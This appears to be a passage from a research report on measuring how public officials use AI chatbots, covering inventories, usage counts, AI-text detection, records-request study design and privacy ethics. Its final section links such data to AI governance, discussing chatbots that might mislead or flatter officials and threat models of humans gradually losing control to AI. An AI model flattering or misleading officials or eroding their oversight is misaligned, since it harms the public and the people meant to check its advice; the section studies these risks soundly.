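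The inventories kept by the IRS, the tax agency, show how much such lists can leave out. The IRS listed 49 uses publicly in December 2024 and 107 internally, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agencies may lawfully withhold sensitive entries and some research, which explains much of the gap. But the internal list was incomplete too. Officials said the IRS had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases, but the list omitted them. A project to identify possible insider threats began in November 2022 and didn't appear until June 2025. The IRS also later deleted some entries that turned out not to involve AI.

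### The UK register

The UK publishes descriptions of individual tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The register had 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI website, put the number at 125. The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every eligible tool that departments had identified by March 2025, so much of the growth probably reflects departments publishing records for tools they had already identified.

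The register covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about particular people or organisations. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), departments don't have to record, for example, individual civil servants' ad hoc use of Copilot, such as to summarise meetings. The register also generally leaves out models that inform broad policy. If a minister asked ChatGPT which of three housing policies to choose, the register wouldn't include it, although the minister might have delegated more judgment than a caseworker using a registered tool.

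Departments enforce the rule partly through budgets. Murray (2026) explains in *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that a team must commit to publishing a record before it can get money for an eligible tool. Free chatbot accounts need no budget, so this check doesn't cover them. Murray also says that no single system counts every AI tool in use across government, so 125 can't be the UK total.

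### Usage counts

Usage counts come from the software, so they are more reliable than people's memories. But many figures that governments publish measure access, not use. For example, an official at the Office of Management and Budget said in a speech that FedScoop covered that more than three quarters of large federal agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot in 2025.

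The official count of 3.4 million federal AI users in May 2026 exceeds the entire civilian federal workforce, so it presumably includes military personnel or contractors, or counts some people more than once. Counts of products are also a poor measure of use. Government Executive found 102 inventory entries that involved a version of Copilot, but one entry could cover a test by five people or a service for a whole department.

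A vendor or a pilot programme could report much more useful numbers, but the choice of number would still matter. Suppose an agency buys licences for all 10,000 of its employees, 4,000 use them in a given month, and 400 of those send most of the prompts. The agency could truthfully report that all its employees have AI, that 40% use it, or that 4% account for most of the use.

Usage counts would be especially valuable alongside released logs, because they show how much is missing. Suppose a city releases 3,000 threads, of which 600 (20%) delegate judgment, and the software's own count shows that staff had 60,000 threads in the same period. The city has then released only 5% of them. Depending on what the unreleased threads contain, the share of all threads that delegate judgment could be anywhere from 1% (600 of 60,000) to 96% (57,600 of 60,000), so applying the 20% figure to all of them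 requires strong assumptions. A city could still have the count after its software had deleted the chats.

Usage data from a government's own licences leaves out free and personal accounts. A vendor's report on its government customers would probably omit Lee Spell's 1,974 sessions, because a free account doesn't necessarily identify its owner as a city manager. Vendors also have a commercial reason to publish whichever figure makes adoption look highest.

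### AI text detection

Researchers can look for AI-written text in published documents without asking the government for anything. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources connected to government. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with others from 2021, before chatbots were widely available. Pangram, a commercial detector, split each document into passages, classified each passage, and gave the document a score from 0 (no AI text) to 1 (all AI text).

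The average scores in 2021 were almost zero. By 2026 they had reached 0.05 for the American sources (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for the Chinese ones (0.02 to 0.12). These intervals overlap too much to show which country's sources contain more AI text. Scores differ much more between individual sources than between the two countries.

| Source | Documents in 2026 | Score in 2021 | Score in 2026 | 95% interval, 2026 |
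|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | | |
| Commentary in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily* | 100 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Internet regulator (CAC) | 100 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Science ministry briefings | 42 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| State Council policy documents | 19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Official policy commentary | 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Other ministries' policy documents | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
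| **United States** | | | | |
| *Military Review*, an army journal | 35 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| News from the defence research agency DARPA | 13 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
| *Federal Register*, the government's official journal | 86 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| White House science office (OSTP) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

A score of 0.05 could mean that one document in twenty is entirely AI-written or that every document contains a few AI-written sentences. The national averages give each source equal weight, so the science office's five documents count as much as the *Federal Register*'s 86. Weighting every document equally would change the scores to about 0.04 for the US and 0.08 for China.

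The science office's interval looks precise only because of how Atkinson and O'Bryan calculated it. They repeatedly resampled the documents they had, and since the office's five releases all scored zero, every resample did too. If AI had written a fifth of the office's releases, a random sample of five would still include no AI-written ones about a third of the time.

Atkinson and O'Bryan conclude that AI text appears further from policymaking in the US than in China, where the internet regulator and the science ministry have high scores. The evidence for this contrast is weak. Formal policy documents from China's State Council and other ministries scored almost zero, while the highest score came from newspaper commentary. The regulator's documents include news and commentary as well as rules, and the paper's high-scoring example is an essay praising a new policy. In both countries, the detector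 seems to have found more AI text in writing about government work than in the rules themselves.

The low scores for rules don't prove that officials wrote them without AI. Detectors can miss text that people have paraphrased and perform worse on types of writing they weren't built for. Outside evidence on Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is limited. Pangram also helped fund the study, although independent evaluations have rated it the strongest commercial detector.

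The near-zero scores from 2021 are good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes older government prose for AI text. They are weaker evidence for text written in 2026, because officials who read a lot of chatbot prose may have started to write like it. Pangram scored a 2026 notice about reorganising a health department office at 0.51. Without a chat log, nobody outside the department can tell whether a chatbot drafted the notice, an official used one to tidy it up, or the detector made a mistake.

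Like text matching, even a perfect detector would measure how much drafting governments delegate to AI but reveal little about how much judgment they delegate. Detection is most useful where other sources are missing. For example, the two highest American scores came from publications of the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventory.

### Checking one source against another

Released logs, such as those from the Washington cities, can show how well a detector works on government documents. A good detector should give a high score to Everett's letter about police drones, which ChatGPT wrote in full. The Bellingham mayor's grant letter would test the detector on text written partly by a person and partly by AI.

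A larger comparison could measure a text detector's error rates. Suppose a city releases its chatbot logs, and researchers match them to 200 finished documents and find that 60 began as chatbot drafts. The detector flags 30 of those 60 and two of the other 140, so it catches 50% of AI drafts and wrongly flags about 1.4% of the rest. In a neighbouring city that refused to release logs, the detector flags 12% of documents. Correcting for the error rates gives an estimate that 22% of that city's documents began as chatbot drafts.

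That estimate assumes officials in both cities edit their AI drafts about equally. If the second city's officials rewrite more and the detector catches only 30% of their AI drafts, the true share is 37%. The logs could also be incomplete, since the two apparent false alarms might be documents that somebody drafted with AI on a private account.

Researchers can use surveys to check no-records replies. In Gallup's survey, 21% of public employees were frequent AI users. If staff used AI at that rate and independently of each other, the chance that an office of 20 people had no frequent user would be 0.79²⁰, or under 1%. The true chance is higher because colleagues have similar jobs and managers, and because Gallup's question covers more than chatbots. Still, when an office of 20 desk workers reports no records, a researcher should suspect a poor search or missing chats before concluding that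 nobody there uses AI.

A survey of the office itself would be better. Suppose a council with 200 staff says it has no chat logs, and researchers survey 100 employees at random. Thirty say they use chatbots for work, 18 of them only on private accounts and 12 on council accounts. The use of council accounts suggests that the council either didn't keep its chats or didn't find them. Since other staff used only private accounts, the survey also suggests that the council should have asked staff to search their own accounts.

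Researchers can also use chat logs to check survey answers. If a city releases chats from 50 employees and only 40 of them say in a survey that they use AI, a fifth of these AI users didn't report it. The check would work best if the survey came before the records request, because employees who have just exported their chats for a reporter are likely to remember using AI.

An inventory entry is often easy to check. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a small federal agency, states in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) that it doesn't use AI to transcribe or summarise meetings. A single AI-written meeting summary from the period would disprove this, but failing to find one wouldn't be enough to confirm it.

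Researchers can also use two incomplete lists to estimate how many AI tools are missing from both. Suppose an agency's inventory lists 40 tools, records requests turn up 30, and 20 appear in both. The requests found half of the inventory's tools. If they also found half of all the tools, the total is 30 / 0.5 = 60. Since the two lists contain 50 different tools, about ten are missing from both.

This method works only if being on one list doesn't affect a tool's chance of being on the other. US agencies may withhold an inventory entry on the same grounds as a record under FOIA, and the UK register's exemptions follow the UK's FOI law. If the agency also had 40 tools that neither source could reveal, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total was 100. A text detector doesn't depend on those exemptions, but it could reveal a secret tool only if the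 tool's writing ended up in a published document.

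## How should a study be designed to reduce these biases?

A good study would ask a random sample of public bodies for a small, precisely defined set of chats, and would count every outcome, including refusals and requests that get no reply. No published study of officials' chats appears to have done both.

*AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* (Chen, 2025), a study of a related subject, shows how much the design matters. In October 2024, Chen asked 44 British public bodies how they redacted documents and whether they used AI to do it. Thirty answered, and only one reported using an AI tool, so Chen concluded that adoption was very limited. But Chen chose the bodies by hand and excluded any that still refused after a narrower request, and only four of the ten government bodies answered. Any of the 14 bodies that didn't answer might use AI, so the share of the 44 that do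 could be anywhere from 2% to 34%. Fifteen of the bodies that answered said they held no information. If their use of AI is also treated as unknown, the upper limit is 68%.

Some of these problems came from the questions themselves. Chen asked public bodies to describe their standards and their biggest challenges, but the law only requires them to release information they have already recorded. A reply of "not held" may therefore mean only that nobody had written a description down.

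### The protocol

| Step | Error it reduces | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the target quantity | Switching between staff, threads and decisions once the results are in | The target may miss what matters most |
| 2. Draw bodies at random within chosen states | Picking places known for AI or for openness | Some of the chosen bodies won't answer, and other states may differ |
| 3. Ask for a few posts and weeks | Refusals on cost or breadth | Rare decisions fall outside the sample |
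| 4. Ask for account lists and usage counts | Not knowing how many chats are missing | Private accounts don't appear |
| 5. Ask for the chats, then the finished documents | Guessing what the official did with a reply | Some advice leaves no document |
| 6. Send everyone the same letter, citing the law | Differences caused by wording | Officials may react differently to the same letter |
| 7. Register the plan in advance | Reporting only the striking results | The plan itself may be poor |
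| 8. Set a cut-off date | Stopping when the result looks interesting | Some answers arrive too late |
| 9. Challenge a random share of refusals and no-records replies | Guessing what those answers hide | Some appeals fail, and some chats no longer exist |
| 10. Code every outcome | Quietly dropping bodies that didn't help | The content of missing chats is still unknown |

### Choosing what to count, and where

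To measure how often senior officials delegate judgment, researchers could estimate the share of working weeks in which a city's planning director let a chatbot settle at least one question. Sampling four weeks from each of 100 directors gives a total of 400 weeks, however many chats the directors had. This keeps one heavy user from dominating the result, as can happen when researchers measure a share of chat threads. However, a week with one minor judgment counts the same as a week with ten serious ones.

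A study of lawmaking should start with a sample of laws. Researchers could draw 200 ordinances at random from city codes and request any AI chats used to draft each one. Transformer instead asked local governments for chats used in writing laws, which left officials to decide which laws and chats to include. Naming each ordinance would leave officials less to decide.

The choice of state matters because no sampling method can recover chats that the law lets every city withhold. Washington State is a good candidate because its archives treat work chats as public records and its deliberative exemption ends once the agency has acted. Kentucky is a poor one after the Louisville ruling, and it is one of the five states that limit their records laws to residents. However, results from states that release chats describe only those states, where officials may be more careful about what they type.

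Within each state, researchers should list every eligible city, group the cities by size and draw from each group at random. This would prevent the kind of selection that made Bellingham and Everett the focus of Sanford's reporting, though it would not make reluctant cities answer.

### Why "all logs" is the wrong request

In February 2023 a reporter for 404 Media sent 60 requests to state education departments and a few large school districts, asking how they were preparing teachers for ChatGPT. According to 404 Media's *American Schools Were Deeply Unprepared for ChatGPT, Public Records Show*, a request could then capture everything school districts were saying about the chatbot. The reporter thinks any records officer would now call the same request "overbroad", because too many documents mention ChatGPT. A request for every employee's chats, rather than for documents about ChatGPT, has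 the same problem.

Vague requests are no better. Choi mentions a recent request to a California city for "generative AI records". One official might take that to mean only chats, while another might also include every policy, invoice and email about AI.

The newsletter foiaday tried a broad request and then a narrower one in January 2026. The broad request, to three Illinois police bodies, covered all their employees, and the newsletter's author expected extensions and perhaps a demand to narrow it. Later that month foiaday (2026) asked for the chats of four office-holders: a village mayor and police chief, and a county executive and sheriff. The second request is much closer to what a study needs, although it still covered two years and the author chose the places partly out of interest in a home town.

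Sampling weeks reduces the work further. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager, averaged 56 sessions a month, so four random weeks would contain about 52 of his 1,974 sessions. An official could read those in an afternoon. The sample would probably miss the three-minute session on backflow fees, but samples from 100 city managers should include some sessions like it.

Researchers should choose officials by the post they hold, so that they don't end up with those best known for using AI. They should also include whoever writes the mayor's letters, since a mayor's own account can be empty while an assistant's contains the drafts.

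### Counts first, then chats

In October 2025 Brody Ford, a Bloomberg reporter, asked the University of Connecticut for its ChatGPT contracts and for screenshots of the administrator page showing monthly totals of active users and messages. The request, which the university published as *FOI #25-442* (2025), said that Ford wanted no personal information and that California State University had released the same figures.

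A request for existing usage totals is a good model because nobody has to redact a chat. The Prison Policy Initiative's *A guide to public records requests for advocates seeking reform* warns that agencies don't have to create new documents, but a screenshot of an existing page avoids that problem. Comparing the totals with a later release of chats shows roughly how much use the release leaves out. Contracts and account lists would show only who has access.

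Two more easily obtained records are worth requesting at this stage. foiaday asks agencies for their retention schedules and for logs of all the requests they received. The schedule helps a researcher judge whether an agency's claim to have no records is plausible. The log shows whether somebody had already asked for chats, in which case staff may have become more careful.

Asking for counts first warns staff, who may then write their chats with an audience in mind. Researchers should therefore request chats only from weeks before their first letter. This works where chats are kept for a year or more. Where software deletes them after 30 days, those weeks may be gone before the second letter arrives, so researchers should request counts and chats together and accept that the chats will cover only the previous month.

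Researchers should seek finished documents last, because asking officials to work out which ones contain AI text would require them to do research. It's easier to read the released chats, look for the matching ordinance or report on the city's website, and then send a short request for any letters, drafts and covering emails that aren't public.

### The letter

For a city that deletes chats quickly, the letter could read as follows.

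> Under the [state] Public Records Act, I request:
>
> 1. Monthly totals of active users and messages for each AI chatbot the city provides, from January 2026 to today. A screenshot of the administrator's usage page is enough.
> 2. The rules and software settings for how long the city keeps chats with these chatbots.
> 3. Every prompt and reply, with its date and time, from work-related chats that the holders of these posts began in these weeks: [posts and weeks]. Please include every AI chatbot or assistant, on any account or device.
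>
> Please leave out personal chats and tell me how many you left out. Please replace junior employees' names with codes, using the same code for each person throughout. Please pause any automatic deletion that would affect the chats I am requesting. If you find no chats that match item 3, please tell me which accounts you searched and whether you asked the people concerned.

The city doesn't have to answer the questions at the end, but many records officers probably would.

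Small changes in a request's wording can change what a city has to release. Rose Terse's April 2023 request to the Seattle police covered only chats on city-owned devices. By July, Terse's requests to other departments also covered chats used for work on any device. If officers had used ChatGPT only on their own phones, a department could truthfully have sent nothing under the April wording and hundreds of chats under the July wording.

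Citing the law in a records request generally brings more answers, although the Italian experiment found the opposite in the South. Researchers could omit the citation from requests to a random fifth of the cities to see whether it helps or hurts.

The study should also specify how chat histories are exported and in what format. foiaday's instructions for ChatGPT are to open Settings, go to Data Controls and click "Export data". OpenAI then emails a link to a compressed file of the account's whole history, and somebody has to pick out the right weeks and remove personal chats. If the city manages the account, an administrator should do the export so that employees can't delete chats first. If the data file is too hard to read, as UK officials said of Peter Kyle's, a dated plain-text copy is enough.

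Researchers should ask for chats as files, because links can stop working. Spokane's police released their first eight chats as links to pages on OpenAI's website, according to the exchange in *ChatGPT chat history (Spokane Police Department)* (Terse, 2023). Researchers should also check each file as soon as it arrives. The last prompt in Spokane's final release appeared to be cut off, and Terse had to ask for the rest.

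### Registering the plan and setting a cut-off date

Before sending any requests, the researchers should file the quantity they want to estimate, their list of cities, the request letter and their coding rules with a research registry. Otherwise they could find that 3% of weeks contain a delegated judgment, notice that 10% of planning directors delegated one at least once, and publish only the larger number. Both figures might be correct, but readers should know which one the researchers planned to measure.

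Researchers should keep the preregistered plan private until they have sent the requests, as some registries allow. They should also send all the requests on the same day. The sites MuckRock and WhatDoTheyKnow publish requests as people send them, so officials in one city could otherwise read a request to another city before receiving their own. Officials may also copy their neighbours' answers.

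The cut-off date is harder to choose. Terse sent the same request to three Washington police departments on the same day in July 2023.

| Department | First substantive answer | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | No records, after 1 day | Chats released after 15 days, once Terse had asked about the search |
| Tacoma | No records, after 6 days | Closed |
| Spokane | Eight chats, after 14 weeks | Last instalment after about 30 weeks |

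After one week, a researcher would have had no chats from any of the governments. With a three-month cut-off, the researcher would have counted Spokane as unresponsive, even though its staff had written several times to say they were still searching.

Three departments are too few to generalize from, but other figures also suggest a long wait. JLARC, the Washington state legislature's audit committee, reported in its *2018 Public Records Report* (2020) that agencies in the state took an average of 16 days to close a request in 2018, and it reported that the average had risen to 24 days by 2024. But most requests are simpler than one for chats, and some agencies are much slower. The Seattle School District averaged 118 days, according to The Answer Seattle's *How fast are WA agencies?* Some of 404 Media's requests took years.

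Nine months seems a reasonable limit on waiting for answers. The researchers should record the date of each answer, so that readers can see what the estimate would have been after three or six months. They also have to check their inbox regularly to avoid missing payment deadlines. Seattle's police charged Terse only $1.25 for each of two instalments, but treated a request as abandoned if the requester didn't pay within 30 days.

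### Challenging a random share of the answers

Terse's question led Kent to release records after it had first said it had none. The published exchange with Tacoma (Terse (2023), *ChatGPT chat history (Tacoma Police Department)*) contains no such question. Tacoma's police said that ChatGPT was "not a program" the department used. That may well be true, but the department might have said the same if individual officers had used free accounts without telling anyone.

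Researchers can challenge a random sample of answers, because they can't challenge every one and couldn't generalise from only the suspicious ones. Suppose 120 cities receive the letter, 50 release chats and 30 reply that they have none. The researchers ask ten of those 30, chosen at random, how staff searched, and four of the ten then find chats. The best estimate is that 12 of the 30 had chats, which raises the total from 50 cities to 62.

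Ten is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 20 of the 30. That is still much better than knowing only that the number lies between 0 and 30. The estimate will still be too low if some cities search badly both times.

The same method works for refusals but is riskier. A failed appeal can produce a ruling that other cities cite, as Louisville's did, so a study could make chats harder for everyone else to obtain. Researchers should get legal advice before appealing in a state that hasn't yet ruled on chats.

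### Coding the outcomes

| Outcome | What it shows about a sampled week |
|---|---|
| Released | Code the threads |
| Partly released | Code the legible threads and leave the rest unknown |
| No records, with a convincing search and no sign of use in the counts | Probably no delegation |
| No records, unexplained | Unknown |
| Refused | Unknown; note the legal ground |
| Silent at the cut-off | Unknown; note whether staff were still searching |

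These labels aren't enough by themselves. *Shadows of Transparency* (2026), which looks for signs of obstruction in published data on requests, describes an agency that answered requests and applied exemptions lawfully, but released information so incomplete that it was meaningless. Counting such an answer as a partial release would overstate how much information a study had obtained. Coders should also record how many threads they could classify. If a city withholds anything, they should ask for a log of what it withheld.

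Coding every outcome lets anyone calculate bounds, even though some data are still missing. In the planning study, suppose that 160 of the 400 weeks are unknown and that 24 of the other 240 contain a delegated judgment. The share of all weeks that contain one is then between 6% (24 of 400) and 46% (184 of 400). Reporting only the 10% from the known weeks (24 of 240) would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

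### More cities, fewer threads

*GovChat*'s 3,216 threads are less informative than they look, because threads from the same jurisdiction tend to be alike. Suppose a jurisdiction supplies *m* threads, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average is

[*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ*σ²] / *m*² = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

If the threads were independent, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The expression in the last brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which repeated sampling from the same jurisdictions increases that variance. With an equal number of threads from each of 15 jurisdictions and a *ρ* of 0.05, it is about 11.7, so *GovChat*'s threads carry as much information as 276 independent ones.

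Asking more places would help a great deal, but collecting more threads from the same 15 would hardly help. As *m* grows, the equivalent number of independent threads from those 15 places approaches but never exceeds 15 / 0.05, or 300.

| Jurisdictions | Threads from each | Total threads | Design effect | Equivalent independent threads | Margin of error on a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 214 | 3,216 | 11.7 | 276 | ±4.7 points |
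| 150 | 2 | 300 | 1.05 | 286 | ±4.6 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 1.45 | 414 | ±3.9 points |
| 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 1.45 | 1,034 | ±2.4 points |

Two threads from each of 150 jurisdictions would be slightly more informative than all of *GovChat*, with less than a tenth of the reading.

The value of 0.05 for *ρ* is an assumption. *GovChat* would provide as much information as about 1,026 independent threads if *ρ* were 0.01, but only as much as 74 if *ρ* were 0.2. Its researchers could estimate *ρ* from their own data, which would help anyone planning the next study.

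Taking ten threads from every city also means that a sampled thread represents more threads in some cities than in others. It represents 1,000 in a city with 10,000 threads, but ten in a city with 100. The researchers need the usage counts to weight the sampled threads properly, and very unequal weights cancel some of the gain in precision. The planning study avoids most of this problem because each city has one planning director and contributes four weeks.

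Greater precision also requires more requests. In the first round of the North Carolina experiment, one county in five released its emails. At that rate, researchers would have to write to 750 cities to get chats from 150. The margin of error would be small, but with four-fifths of the cities missing, the bounds on the share of cities that delegate judgment would still be 80 points apart. Researchers would do better to put some of that effort into follow-up letters.

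### The burden on small offices

Washington agencies spent more than 1.2 million hours and $103 million on 396,442 requests in 2022, according to the Association of Washington Cities (2024). That is about three hours and $260 per request. At that rate, 750 requests would take 2,250 hours and cost the public $195,000. Requests for chats probably take longer than average, so the cost could be several times higher.

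Records requests that a large city would barely notice can burden a small town. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, the clerk who answers requests also handles budgets, payments and tax disputes, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). In a survey of 330 American requesters, respondents found local and state records easier to get than federal ones but complained of high fees and rudeness. The researchers suggested that small governments without dedicated records staff are more likely to see requesters as a nuisance, according to the Brechner FOI Project's *Public record requesters face rudeness, high fees, from local governments*.

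Small towns like Panton will often fail to answer, so a study meant to describe all places will mainly describe larger ones. It would be more honest to limit the target to cities above, say, 5,000 people. If small towns matter to the study, researchers could ask each for records covering only one post and one week.

A study's requests would also arrive at a bad time. *People are requesting more government records than ever* (Massoglia, 2026) reports that federal agencies received over 1.5 million requests in 2024, and Newsroom America reports a record 1.7 million in 2025. Some of the growth comes from companies that turn records into sales leads. Two of them, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year, and a third, NationGraph, claims to send 10,000 a day. AI has also made requests easier to write. David Cuillier of the University of Florida concluded that at least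 29% of the requests the US Department of Education received in July 2026 were written partly or wholly by AI.

It's hard to tell how much of the surge AI caused. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a rise in the number or complexity of submissions to public services, including records offices. They warn that their method can't establish the cause, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Washington's figures are consistent with AI playing a partial role. Requests per reporting agency rose by about 4% between 2018 and 2022 and by about 19% between 2022 and 2024, although the agencies that reported weren't the same each year.

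Whether or not AI is increasing the number of records requests, some officials believe it is. Chautauqua County in New York blamed AI when its law department asked for another $105,982 to hire a paralegal, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). Officials could easily mistake a study's hundreds of identical letters about chatbots for more AI-generated requests.

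### New limits on requests

Governments can discourage requests much faster than they can hire staff. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had made access harder in 14 of their 84 cases, and that Australia had considered bringing back fees for FOI requests. They note that such measures tend to deter poorer people most. Even a $20 fee would add $15,000 to the cost of a study that makes 750 requests.

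Some American states already limit records requests by law. California has declared that AI systems are not members of the public, and Indiana lets agencies charge requesters from other states, serve residents first and refuse requests they suspect of data scraping, according to Newsroom America. Washington has had a narrower rule since 2017. Under a Washington State Legislature statute, an agency may refuse an automated request if the same requester sends several within 24 hours and answering them would seriously disrupt its work.

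A careful study can probably comply with all of these requirements. A named person should sign each letter and send only one to each agency, and a partner in Indiana should send the letters to agencies in that state. An agency could still suspect scraping, so the letter should name the university and give a phone number. Including these details may affect who answers, but refusals by suspicious officials would harm the study more.

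Comparisons over time will be harder because disclosure rules change. If Indiana's cities release fewer chats in 2027 than in 2025, the new law could explain the drop even if officials are using AI more. Researchers should record which rules applied on the day they sent each request.

Universities could also reduce the burden on clerks by pooling their requests and sharing the results, so that several teams don't request the same chats. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that agencies should publish commonly requested information before anyone asks. Monthly totals of chatbot use would be an easy first step.

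### Employees who never agreed to take part

In *Reflecting on the use of freedom of information requests in mental health research*, Archard, Tangen and colleagues (2023) draw on their own studies of mental health and child welfare to discuss the ethics of using FOI requests in research. Chat logs raise a more serious ethical problem than the statistics such requests usually seek, because employees often write prompts without expecting anyone else to read them. The Washington logs included job applications and college essays.

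Researchers can legally obtain this material, but that doesn't mean they should. An ethics board might approve the project without close review because released records are public, which would be wrong. But asking every employee for consent would bias the sample again, because those with something to hide would refuse.

Removing personal chats doesn't always protect employees' privacy. When Kent's police released their ChatGPT logs, the covering letter named an employee and said the city had redacted that person's sessions because they were unrelated to city business. The letter is now on MuckRock's website, so anyone can learn that the employee used ChatGPT for something other than work, which is of no use to a study of delegation.

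Senior officials have a weaker claim to privacy when they make public decisions, which is another reason to sample senior posts. The city should replace the names of assistants and other junior staff with codes before releasing the records. If it doesn't, the researchers should do so on the day the files arrive. They should also remove residents' details, and publish their coding decisions and short excerpts instead of raw logs. In a small city, even "the planning director" identifies one person, so the researchers should report results for a whole state or for a group of similarly sized cities.

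Any model that helps code the logs should run on the researchers' own computers, because pasting the logs into a commercial chatbot would send residents' emails to another company. State universities are public bodies, so someone could file a records request for their researchers' unredacted files. Those researchers should delete the files as soon as their plan and the law allow.

The ethics board should also decide in advance what happens if a log contains evidence of wrongdoing, because the decision is easier to make fairly before anyone knows who is involved. For example, a random sample of contracting chats might include another employee trying to exclude a bidder, as in Bellingham. Reporting it could end the employee's career based on a few prompts, but not reporting it could leave the public paying for a rigged contract.

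## What could the data tell researchers in AI alignment and governance?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, and AI governance researchers study the rules and institutions that keep those systems under control. Both groups have little evidence about what happens when public officials use AI at work, and the officials' chats with AI could supply some.

| Question | Records needed | Finding that suggests yes | Finding that suggests no |
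|---|---|---|---|
| Are officials gradually losing control? | Several years of chats and finished documents from the same posts | They hand over more decisions and catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes | They hand over no more than before, and catch mistakes as often |
| Does human review work? | Chats, later drafts and final texts | Wrong claims disappear while right ones survive | Both survive equally often |
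| Do chatbots mislead or flatter officials? | Full replies, with dates and model names | Newer models still invent facts and praise weak drafts | Newer models rarely do |
| Do existing tests reflect government work? | Prompts with their attachments | Models that do well on the tests also do well on officials' tasks | The rankings differ |
| Do staff follow the rules on AI? | Dated policies, chats, usage counts and published documents | Documents carry the labels that the rules require | AI-written documents lack them |

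### Losing control by small steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Many other accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. A government needs workers to tax and officials to carry out its orders, and those officials can use their discretion or refuse. If AI does the work instead, the government has less reason to keep citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

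Competition would push governments and companies to hand work over to AI, because those that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind. People's loss of influence in one area would also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suited them. Eventually people might be unable to influence what happened to them, even if every AI system had done exactly what its users asked.

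In the milder version of this future, elections continue, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Lee Spell's chats from Kingsland show a little of this, and Transformer presented them as an example of how AI can erode human judgment. But Spell is one busy city manager with a free account, and his case is very far from the argument's conclusion. Chat logs can test only the first step of the argument, which is whether officials rely on AI for more and more of their thinking, and not whether a government that does so will stop serving its citizens.

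Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in making policy and the complexity of legislation, since people can't control laws they don't understand. Their argument implies that officials in a single office would edit AI drafts less, review them faster and reject fewer of them over time. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, lists similar warning signs in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): how often people override AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

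These signs are hard to interpret because a better chatbot deserves fewer rejections. Suppose an official asks for 100 recommendations a year.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | All rejections | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Later, with a better chatbot | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Later, with a less careful official | 20 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
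| Later, with both | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Rejections fall from 20 to 9 whether the chatbot improves or the official stops paying attention. In the last row, which is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment, the official accepts four bad recommendations a year, just as before, so the city's decisions look no worse. But the official now catches only 20% of the chatbot's mistakes instead of 80%, and would be little help if the chatbot got worse.

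A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects more generally that measures of AI adoption don't distinguish between uses that give people power and uses that take it away. For example, a programmer whose code all comes from AI may be able to build much more than before. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the harm in deferring to an AI depends on whether people end up with false beliefs or act against their own values. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful and harmful reliance as an open research question. Interviews would help because Spell could say whether ChatGPT let him pursue his own plans for Kingsland or mostly supplied the plans.

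Rejection rates can also miss what Boudreaux calls "agenda control", in which AI chooses the options that people see. An official who rejects four of a chatbot's five suggestions and accepts the fifth has a high rejection rate, but is still choosing an option the chatbot proposed. Logs are unusually good evidence of agenda control. Boudreaux tries to write down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, and researchers could code whether officials do the same. If the share of opening prompts that contain the official's own proposal falls from 60% to 20% over three years, AI is probably setting more of the agenda.

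The same problem affects a more mathematical approach. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that there is no widely accepted measure of this erosion. They propose counting "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome, and tracking how many people and how many AI systems the smallest ones contain. On a five-member council that decides by majority vote, any three members form such a group. If a chatbot starts to draft every ordinance, the smallest group is still three people. Moon and Boudreaux therefore treat agenda control as a separate way for people to lose power. Detecting it would require records of how the proposals came about.

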